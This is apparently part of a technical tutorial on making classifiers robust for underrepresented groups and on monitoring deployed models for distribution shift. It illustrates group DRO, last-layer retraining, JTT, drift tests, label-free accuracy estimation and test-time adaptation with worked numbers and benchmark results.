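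Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the training data. Once the network fits every example, the training loss is near zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing left to correct even if the model fails on new members of the small group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show how far training and test accuracy can differ. They trained a standard model to tell bright squares from dark ones when the brightness of the background almost always predicted the correct answer. The model was right on 100% of the training images in every group but on only 1.8% of the test images in its worst group.

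Sagawa and colleagues combine group DRO with strong regularisation, using either heavy weight decay or early stopping. A network that can't memorise the small group has to learn features that work for it. Delzer and Bender tried five strengths of weight decay and generally got the best results at 0.1, which is unusually high.

Sagawa and colleagues also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than their training loss suggests. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.13 for the smallest Waterbirds group and 0.02 for the largest, so the smallest group gains weight even when the training losses are equal.

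On the WILDS comment toxicity task, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, balancing the classes alone did nearly as well.

Group DRO can give too much weight to a group whose labels are noisier than the rest. If 10% of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, even the best possible model has an average log loss of about 0.33 on that group. If the other groups could all reach 0.1, the noisy group would keep gaining weight however well the model did on it, taking weight away from groups that extra training could help. A team can reduce this problem by subtracting from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on that group, such as the held-out loss of a model trained on that group alone.

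### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed, needs group annotation only for a small held-out set:

1. Train a model as usual, without group labels.
2. Discard held-out examples until every group has the same number.
3. Freeze the model and train a new last layer on this balanced set.

The method assumes that standard training already produces the useful features, such as the shape of a bird, but that the last layer gives too much weight to misleading ones, such as the background. Retraining one layer also takes very little compute.

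In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer seemed to help the worst group even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data, a surprising result they called a "free lunch". To explain it, Hill and colleagues, who include LaBonte, first suspected that standard training squeezes the features of each class's training examples together, while those of held-out examples stay spread out and so let the new layer draw a boundary with a wider margin. Their experiments didn't support this idea. The training features had not collapsed together even after more than three times the usual length of training, and a group's margin was a poor guide to accuracy on that group.

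A further experiment varied the balance of both datasets, making the small groups between 5% and 100% of the size of the large ones while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer on the held-out set tended to beat standard training only when that set was better balanced than the training set. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer on data with a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole model on data with that balance. The earlier comparison had favored retraining because on Waterbirds it used validation images that were better balanced than the training images, and on two other datasets it started from models that upsampling had damaged.

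Another method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), improves the balance without group labels. Like MARLA, it gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct label got a low probability $p$. AFR's weights are proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, with an adjustment for class size. Suppose 95 majority examples have $p = 0.95$, five minority examples have $p = 0.3$, and $\gamma = 4$. Each minority example then counts about 13 times as much as a majority one, and the minority's share of total weight rises from 5% to 41%.

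Hill and colleagues' results suggest that a team with a limited annotation budget should spend it on a small, well-balanced held-out set. But the smallest group limits the size of that set. With four groups and eight held-out examples in the smallest, DFR trains on 32 examples, and one mislabeled example makes up an eighth of its group.

### CVaR training

CVaR training needs no group annotation at all. The name comes from conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance. It minimises the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples:

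$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{|S| = \alpha n}\; \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of $\alpha n$ training examples. This also limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. A group's average loss can't exceed the average of its own worst $\alpha n$ examples, and that can't exceed the average of the worst $\alpha n$ examples overall.

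Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 1.5 and 2.5. With $\alpha = 20\%$, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, 2.0, so no group of two or more examples can have an average loss above 2.0, whatever its members have in common. In Hashimoto and colleagues' work, a closely related form of worst-case training kept both groups of simulated users well served.

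Because the method covers every possible group, it also covers irrelevant ones, including the group of all mislabelled examples. If 10% of the labels are wrong and $\alpha$ is 10%, the tenth of examples on which an accurate model does worst will be mostly mislabelled, and training will push the model to fit the wrong labels. A small $\alpha$ also leaves few examples to learn from. Covering the smallest Waterbirds group requires an $\alpha$ of 1.2% or less, which is under one example in a batch of 64.

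### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, uses a first model's mistakes as a substitute for group labels:

1. Train a deliberately weak model, for example by stopping early, so that it can't memorise the hard examples.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model in which each listed example counts several times.

Suppose a first model is 98% accurate on a majority of 950 examples and 60% accurate on a minority of 50. It gets 19 majority and 20 minority examples wrong. If each of these 39 examples counts 20 times in the next round of training, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 5% to about 25%.

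If 10% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong, JTT counts an error whenever the first model gives the true answer for a mislabelled example. The list grows to about 131 examples, about 96 of them mislabelled, so the second model would mainly learn from mistakes in the data.

Researchers have also usually needed an annotated validation set to choose JTT's settings, such as how much each error counts. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists results for CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with validation group labels. Without them it was 40.6%, below the 44.6% for standard training.

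One method groups images by their features, uses an image generator to make more examples of the rare clusters, and applies DFR to a balanced set of generated images. It reached 85.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA without group labels, compared with 88.3% for DFR and 88.9% for group DRO, which both use them. If other teams can reproduce this result, group labels would add only about three points on that dataset. But the tests used photographs of faces, birds, cats and dogs, which general image generators draw well, so the method may not work on medical scans.

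### Comparing the methods without annotation

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on the 12 SubpopBench datasets, training over 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one three times. The table gives worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data had attribute annotations. Without those annotations, group DRO and DFR can only treat each class as a group, so the table doesn't show how well they perform with full annotation.

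| Method | Average of 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CheXpert X-rays | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR training | 57.8% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
| ERM | 59.9% | 69.1% | 41.7% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 60.1% | 71.2% | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| Reweighting by class | 63.6% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 64.2% |
| Resampling by class | 64.3% | 70.0% | 74.3% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO on classes | 64.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% | 64.1% |
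| CRT | 66.1% | 76.3% | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| DFR on classes | 66.2% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 63.8% |

Classifier retraining (CRT) trains a model as usual, then retrains its last layer on a class-balanced sample of the training data. Group DRO did only slightly better than plain resampling, and both methods that retrain the last layer did better than Group DRO and resampling.

DFR's average lead of 6.3 points over ERM comes entirely from four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite), on which it gained between 11 and 34 points. On the other eight, it was about 0.6 points worse than ERM on average.

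Balancing the classes doesn't balance the backgrounds, so class balancing alone doesn't explain DFR's score on Waterbirds. Hill and colleagues' finding probably does. DFR retrains on held-out data, and the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are much better balanced than those in the training set. CRT, which didn't use this better-balanced data, scored 12.7 points lower. Most teams' validation data will be as unbalanced as their training data, so CRT's result is a better guide to what they can expect.

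To find out where balancing helps, Yang and colleagues applied it separately to the features and to the last layer. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in points:

| Main problem in the data | Balancing while training the features | Balancing while training the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
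| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, the features from standard training seem to be good enough, and only the last layer needs to change. When an attribute is rare or absent in the training data, the features themselves may be inadequate. For example, a speech model trained on very little speech in an accent may not have learned to distinguish its vowels, and a new last layer can't recover that information.

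Missing annotation may partly explain the zero for attribute imbalance. Balancing classes doesn't give a rare accent more weight if the accent is equally rare in every class, so annotation might help more than the table shows. It can't help with attributes that have no training examples. For those, a team needs new data or a better pretrained model. On images, Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

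### Choosing a model without group labels

Without group labels, a team can't tell which of its models does best on the worst group, but accuracy on the worst class turns out to be a good substitute. Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop training on six datasets. The table gives the points of worst-group accuracy lost compared with stopping at the ideal moment:

| Stop when this is best on validation data | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert |
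|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| F-1 score on the worst class | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy takes no extra work and gains 13 points on average, about twice as much as DFR gained over ERM. Differences in the selection criterion probably also explain some disagreements between papers, since a new method can look much better than a baseline selected by overall accuracy.

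Selecting models by worst-class accuracy can miss failures in a small group within a large class. Waterbirds on land are 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set. In validation data with the same mix, a model that got every one of them wrong could still be 95% accurate on waterbirds. A method can also still do worse than ERM under this rule. When Yang and colleagues selected both JTT and ERM models by worst-class accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 48.3%, compared with 57.6% for ERM. Teams also need to check precision separately, because it can fall as worst-group accuracy rises.

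### When a group has only a few examples

Most tests of these methods use datasets with dozens or hundreds of examples of each group. Delzer and Bender tested them with far fewer. Apart from one naturally small medical dataset, their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, in which each small group had eight training images and two validation images. In most cases, an irrelevant feature, such as the boldness of a watermark, matched the label 98% of the time in one or both classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy on larger test sets when the methods had correct group labels:

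| Task | Small groups | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Two | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bright or dark square | One | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling face with a watermark | Two | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling face with a watermark | One | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair | Two | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
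| Blond hair | One | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Tumour slides from two hospitals | Two | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Tumour slides from two hospitals | One | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles | None this small | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) works without group labels. It alters each image until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If making a watermark bolder changes the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This creates new examples for the small groups instead of repeating existing ones.

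CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favours it. Although the teacher is meant to be a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods never had. CFKD also reduced performance on the worst group in one version of the tumour slides.

To give every method the same data, however, Delzer and Bender retrained DFR's last layer on 32 of the original training images instead of on held-out ones, which put DFR at a disadvantage. The first model had usually memorised these images, so its loss on them was close to zero and there was almost nothing to correct. On the follicle dataset, where DFR had 93 images per group and the first model still made mistakes on them, DFR did as well as any other method. That dataset has only about 150 test images, so the small differences between methods mean little.

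Having only two validation images per group makes it very hard to choose a model. Each group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model's true accuracy on a group is 80% and another's is 40%, the better model will score higher only about 65% of the time, tie about 27% of the time, and score lower about 8% of the time.

Some of the results show this unreliability. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions a model relies on. For the smiling faces with two small groups, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. Yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the correct ones. It's more likely that a lucky validation score led to the choice of a better model, since worse labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement.

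SpRAy could also miss the groups. On some tumour slides it picked out images with a black bar instead of separating the hospitals, and it sorted the blond-hair photographs by background colour instead of by gender. A team with this little data would probably gain more from collecting a few dozen more examples of the small group than from switching methods. The team should reserve many of those examples for validation.

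### Dividing a data budget between groups

A team that can collect more data may do better by collecting more from the groups that are harder to learn than by following the usual advice to aim for equal numbers from every group. Suppose the error rate on a group with $n_g$ examples is $c_g/\sqrt{n_g}$, with $c_g = 1$ for an easy group and 2 for a hard one. With 500 examples of each, the error rates are 4.5% and 8.9%. With 200 easy and 800 hard examples, both are 7.1%, so the worst group does better. This example assumes that data from one group doesn't help the other, which is rarely quite true.

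Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematical model with experiments on images and text in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. For each of four datasets, they trained models on 343 mixes of four groups. Many unequal mixes did about as well as the equal one, and some did better.

Their measure for this claim was adjusted accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each group, and it can hide a loss in the worst group. In their mathematical model, an input has one feature that determines the label and one that reflects an attribute such as the background. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly these features separate the labels and the attribute values, and $\tau$ is how much the classifier relies on the attribute. If the classes are equally common and the attribute is equally predictive in both, the accuracy on a group is

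$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

with a plus sign for groups that have the usual attribute for their class and a minus sign for the others. A more unequal training mix leads to a larger $\tau$. With $m_1 = m_2 = 2$, the values that Pan and colleagues use, the formula gives:

| Share of each class with its usual attribute | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
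|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal groups) | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 65% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 85.3% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 70.9% |

Moving from 50% to 65% barely changes adjusted accuracy, because the gain in some groups nearly cancels the loss in the others, but it lowers worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points. Equal balance is best for the worst group in this symmetrical example, although a team could reasonably accept 65% if the last few hundred minority examples were very expensive.

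The work's more useful contribution is a method for deciding what data to collect next. It uses a trained model to estimate how clearly the features separate the labels and the attribute, then calculates which small change in the mix would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. For many starting mixes, this change is close to moving straight towards equal balance, but for some it is very different. In three such cases, the calculated direction improved accuracy more than moving straight towards balance did, with the same number of examples added or removed. Pan and colleagues chose those three because their theory predicted a large advantage, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

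The same calculation can guide resampling. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds with a very uneven mix of groups, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without oversampling, 36.6% with oversampling to equal proportions, and 54.1% with oversampling to the calculated mix. Pan and colleagues also gave DFR an unequal held-out set of the same size as its usual balanced one and report no substantial drop in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

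The calculation covers two-valued attributes and becomes much more complicated as the number of attributes grows. A team with many groups can use a cruder approach. It collects a small batch from each group in turn, measures how much each batch improves validation performance on the worst group, and spends the rest of the budget where the improvement was largest.

### Preferences that differ between groups

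Language models raise a further problem, because groups of users may want different answers to the same question. Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

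where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is low if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO averages this loss over all pairs, so the largest group of annotators has the most influence.

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues trained language models to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, giving groups more weight as their loss rises, as in group DRO. They fine-tuned the models on survey data about global opinions and reported better results for the worst-served groups and smaller differences between groups. They called the method group robust preference optimisation, or GRPO, an abbreviation now more common for an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. Also in 2024,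 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which infers the groups from the preferences themselves and so needs no group labels. In 2025, Xu and colleagues made DPO robust to any distribution of preferences close to the training distribution, without using groups.

When groups disagree about which answer is better, no weighting can satisfy all of them. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a short answer to a prompt and 10% prefer a long one. Standard DPO would learn to prefer the short answer with a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 in the majority and 2.30 in the minority. Worst-group training would learn a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 in both. This lowers the minority's loss, but the model no longer prefers either answer, and the average loss doubles. If the model can identify which group a user belongs to, it can give each group the answer it prefers.

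Noisy labels are a particular danger here, because careless annotators can look like a badly served group. If the members of one group click at random, the average loss on their pairs can't fall below 0.69. Worst-group training would keep raising that group's weight and push the model towards predicting 50/50 on every pair. A team can check for this by showing annotators some pairs twice. Those with unusual but real preferences will usually give the same answer both times, while random clickers will contradict themselves about half the time.

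## Watching and adapting a model after release

After release, a team can see a model's inputs and outputs immediately, but the right answers arrive late or never. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, and the developers of a chat assistant seldom find out whether its advice worked. A team can therefore know within hours that its data have changed without knowing whether the model has got worse.

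### Detecting a change in the data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data, such as held-out examples and last week's traffic, could plausibly have come from the same distribution. These tests lose power on raw images or text, which have thousands of dimensions. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of compressing the data first. The best overall was to use the class probabilities that the deployed classifier already produces:

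1. Run the model on held-out examples and on recent ones, and record the probability it gives to each of the $K$ classes.
2. For each class $k$, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of that probability, $Z_k = \max_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$.
3. Convert each gap into a p-value with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. Dividing by $K$ keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$, even though there are $K$ tests.

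They simulated shifts on two image datasets, with $\alpha$ at 5%. The table shows how often the method detected them.

| Shift | 100 recent examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Fewer examples of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Average of all the simulated shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |

A change in the mix of labels was much harder to detect than strong noise. If a test on 100 examples detects no change, that is very weak evidence that the mix is stable.

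With heavy traffic, the test can flag changes too small to matter. For a single output and 1,000 examples in each set, it raises an alarm at a gap of about 6 percentage points. With a million in each, it does so at 0.2 points, a change few teams would care about. A team that tests unchanged data every day at the 5% level should also expect about 18 false alarms a year. It's better to decide beforehand how large a gap matters and respond only if it persists for several days. The tests also assume independent examples, so one person sending hundreds of similar requests can set off an alarm.

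### Why an alarm doesn't show that accuracy fell

Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their method correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The method also detected a harmless shift in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the sixes in its training and test sets differ slightly. By the MAUVE score, two shifts in WildChat prompts were equally large, although one did far more damage.

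Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. When a shop changes its refund policy, for example, the assistant's old answers become wrong, but no test on the assistant's inputs or outputs can detect this.

To find out whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new data from old, then labelling the examples it most confidently classifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labelling 0.1% to 1% of the examples. But the most unusual examples are often harder than the rest, so the model may be much less accurate on them than on the new data as a whole.

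### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods try to estimate accuracy itself without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose one that requires only a confidence threshold. The method sets the threshold $t$ so that, on labelled held-out data, the share of examples with confidence below $t$ equals the model's error rate. It then estimates the error rate in use as the share of live examples with confidence below $t$.

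Suppose a model that sorts support messages gets 900 of 1,000 held-out messages right. The team sets the confidence threshold $t$ to 0.62 so that exactly 100 of those messages fall below it, matching the number of errors. If 240 of the next 1,000 live messages fall below 0.62, the model's estimated accuracy is 76%. The method requires the number of messages below the threshold to keep matching the number of errors, but it doesn't require the model to be right on 62% of the messages it sorts with 62% confidence.

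The table compares it with averaging the model's confidence. Each number is the average gap, in points, between estimated and true accuracy after temperature scaling on familiar data.

| Data in use | Average confidence | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Product reviews by new people | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
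| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The threshold was better in every row, but its errors on new subtypes were large. Su and colleagues found that confidence falls much less than accuracy on these subtypes, which probably explains the large errors.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a symptom checker flags everyone who coughs as a possible pneumonia case. In training, 10% of patients were ill, and the checker flagged 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, or 27% of all patients. It now flags 34%. The cause could be an epidemic, in which more people are ill but the illness looks the same (label shift). Or the checker may have moved to a dusty town, where more people cough but a coughing patient is as likely to have pneumonia as before (covariate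 shift).

| | Training | Epidemic | Dusty town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 33% | 53% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 82% | 76% |

The unlabelled data are identical in the last two columns, so any method that uses only these data and estimates one accuracy correctly must get the other wrong. Only labels or outside knowledge, such as news of an epidemic, can distinguish the two cases.

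### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Teams can also compare the predictions of several models. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that when accuracy under shift rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, agreement under shift also rises linearly with ordinary agreement, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. A team can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy.

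On the WILDS satellite images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121 on the probit scale. For a model with 60% ordinary accuracy, this gives

$$\Phi\big(0.954 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.60) - 0.121\big) = 54.8\%$$

The line fitted to true accuracies gives 53.1%, so the estimate is off by less than 2 points. On the camera traps, the same calculation for a model with 75% ordinary accuracy gives 57%, while the accuracy line gives 67%. But the team would have had a warning, because agreement on the camera traps was only loosely linear, with an $R^2$ of 0.42 compared with 0.995 on the satellite images. Baek and colleagues report average errors of 2 points or less on datasets where the pattern holds.

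The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests. The approach also needs several trained models, which a team that rents one model from a supplier may not have. Models that have learned the same shortcut can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Where these estimates fail

*ODP Bench* tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are reversed. For the last three rows, the test data contained only the group on which models usually do worst.

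| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Comment toxicity, all comments | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Product reviews by new people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Camera traps at new sites | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 |
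| Blond men in CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Ill women in CheXpert X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Only one of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on Waterbirds, none on CelebA, and one on CheXpert. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations. A model that has learned to link blond hair with women may confidently label a blond man "not blond", so its confidence doesn't reveal the error. As a check, they ran five of the methods on single categories of another image dataset, which have no strong spurious correlation, and the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

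This explanation is plausible, but the test itself causes part of the failure. One method, COT, predicts low accuracy when a model predicts labels at different frequencies from those in the validation set. All the Waterbirds test images in this benchmark show waterbirds, while most validation images show landbirds. More accurate models predict more waterbirds and so match the validation labels less, which leads COT to rank the models almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of −0.96. The check on single categories left out methods like COT, which need a mix of labels. The CelebA test group also has only 180 images, so the true ranking is noisy.

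A team with one deployed model usually wants to know where it does worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, trained or prompted a second model to predict which examples a text classifier would get wrong, then ranked 15 domains by the predicted number of errors. On tweets from 15 American cities, Gemma-3-12B worked best as the second model, producing rankings with an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ones. On 15 categories of product reviews, Gemma's average was about zero, and the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 0.39.

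Accuracy varied more between cities (standard deviation 2.8 points) than between product categories (1.5 points). With 3,000 reviews per category, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so even a perfect predictor couldn't match the measured ranking exactly. A wrong ranking also does little harm when the domains are nearly equal in accuracy. In a simulation, the rankings became more reliable as the researchers widened the accuracy gaps. But a team without labels doesn't know how wide the gaps are, so it can't tell how much to trust its ranking.

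### What a few labels are worth

Newer estimators are only modestly more accurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared methods in 18 image tests in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. Estimates from the confidence threshold were off by about 8.5 points on average, and those from the best earlier method, COTT, by 6.7. Their own method, FRAP, which also uses the predictions of a general model such as CLIP, was off by 6.5. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's error rose only to 8.1.

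A random sample of about 25 labelled examples would estimate accuracy as well as FRAP. For a model with 80% accuracy, the estimate from 25 examples is off by 6.4 points on average, and the estimate from 100 is off by 3.2. A labelled sample also works under any kind of shift, including a changed refund policy. Its advantage is smaller for mild shifts, since matching the confidence threshold's 1.6-point error on product reviews would take about 500 labels. But a team can't be sure that its shift is mild without labelling some examples.

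For most products, it makes sense to label a small random sample from each important group at regular intervals. About 100 examples per group, from many different people, are enough to reveal a large drop in performance, while a margin of error of 2 points requires about 1,500. Alarms and label-free estimates help the team decide which groups need extra labels, but the team should keep those extra examples out of the random sample because they would bias its average.

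Many methods for monitoring and adapting a model need a short list of class probabilities, so they don't apply directly to chat assistants, which answer in free text. A team can run drift tests on the topics of messages, but it still needs people to grade a random sample of conversations. If a language model does most of the grading, people should check some of its grades in every group, since it may misjudge one dialect or topic more often than others.

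### Correcting for a changed mix of labels

Once a team knows the kind of shift, it can sometimes repair the model without retraining it. Label shift is the simplest case. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new label frequencies from the model's predictions and its confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer to examples of each true class. If examples within each class look the same as before, then

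$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\; q(y = j)$$

Here $q(\hat y = i)$ is the share of live examples that the model assigns to class $i$, and the probabilities $p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)$ come from labelled held-out data. With $k$ classes, there are $k$ equations for the $k$ unknown frequencies $q(y=j)$.

The symptom checker has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, and it now flags 34% of patients. If $\pi$ is the share who are ill, then

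$$0.34 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{0.34 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 0.20$$

The illness rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. The team can update each patient's probability by multiplying the old odds by $(0.20/0.10)/(0.80/0.90) = 2.25$. A coughing patient's chance of pneumonia rises from 33% to 53%.

The correction relies on three assumptions:

- Examples within each class must look the same as before.
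- The training data must include every class that occurs in use.
- The model's answers must differ enough between classes for the equations to have one solution.

In the dusty town, the formula would still estimate that 20% of patients are ill, although only 12% are. The team can distinguish label shift from covariate shift by checking 100 flagged patients. About 53 should be ill under label shift, and about 33 under covariate shift. Sometimes the share of patients flagged is enough to rule out label shift. With these error rates, the checker must flag between 20% and 90% of patients whatever the illness rate, so if it flags 12% of a large sample, something else has changed.

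Weak models give noisy estimates. Dividing by $0.9 - 0.2$ multiplies any error in the share of flagged patients by 1.4, and with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 the factor would be ten. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives, one that pulls the estimate towards the old frequencies and one that uses the model's full probabilities in a maximum-likelihood calculation.

### Adapting the model to each batch

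Test-time adaptation updates the model itself on unlabelled live data. The best-known method is *Tent* (2020), by Wang and colleagues, which makes the model more confident on the data it receives. It minimises the entropy of the predictions, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. A 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33. In the usual version, each batch goes through three steps:

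1. Recalculate the mean and spread that the network's batch-normalisation layers use to standardise its features, using the new batch.
2. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
3. Adjust the scale and offset of those layers to lower it, leaving the other weights alone.

Standardising the features can help when a shift affects every image in a similar way, such as when a new camera makes them all darker, because it removes much of the difference.

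Standardising features with each incoming batch's own mean and spread can fail badly when batches are small or unbalanced. Suppose a feature averages 3 for tumour slides and −3 for healthy ones. In a balanced batch the mean is 0, and standardising keeps the two classes apart. In a batch of tumour slides alone the mean is 3, so subtracting it moves every slide to around 0, halfway between the classes. The mean and spread are also unreliable when a batch has only a few slides. In 2023, Niu and colleagues found that small batches, unbalanced classes and mixtures of several shifts could all make test-time adaptation unstable, and identified batch normalisation as a major cause.

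Entropy is also a poor substitute for accuracy. A model can reach zero entropy by predicting the same class for every input with full confidence. If it already misclassifies blond men with high confidence, lowering the entropy can only strengthen the mistake. *Tent* has no labels to correct such errors, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that they can build up from batch to batch. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes later methods that add safeguards. EATA updates the model only on low-entropy examples, and SAR steers the model toward weights at which small changes barely affect the entropy. Skipping uncertain examples avoids some bad updates, but it doesn't remove confident errors.

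A model that changes with every batch is also hard to test, because the version in use may differ from the one the team approved. A team that tries this method should keep the original weights, reset the model to them regularly, and compare the original and adapted versions on the same labelled sample. Leaving the model fixed is usually safer when many examples of the same class arrive together, as happens when a hospital scans all its suspected cases on one day.

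### Deciding when to retrain

Retraining on recent labelled data is slower, but it can handle both new inputs and changes in the correct answers. How often to retrain depends on how fast accuracy falls, which a team can estimate by training a model on its data up to, say, January and scoring it on each later month. Frequent retraining would have been a waste for the Amazon reviews, where models trained on older data did almost as well as those trained on newer data.

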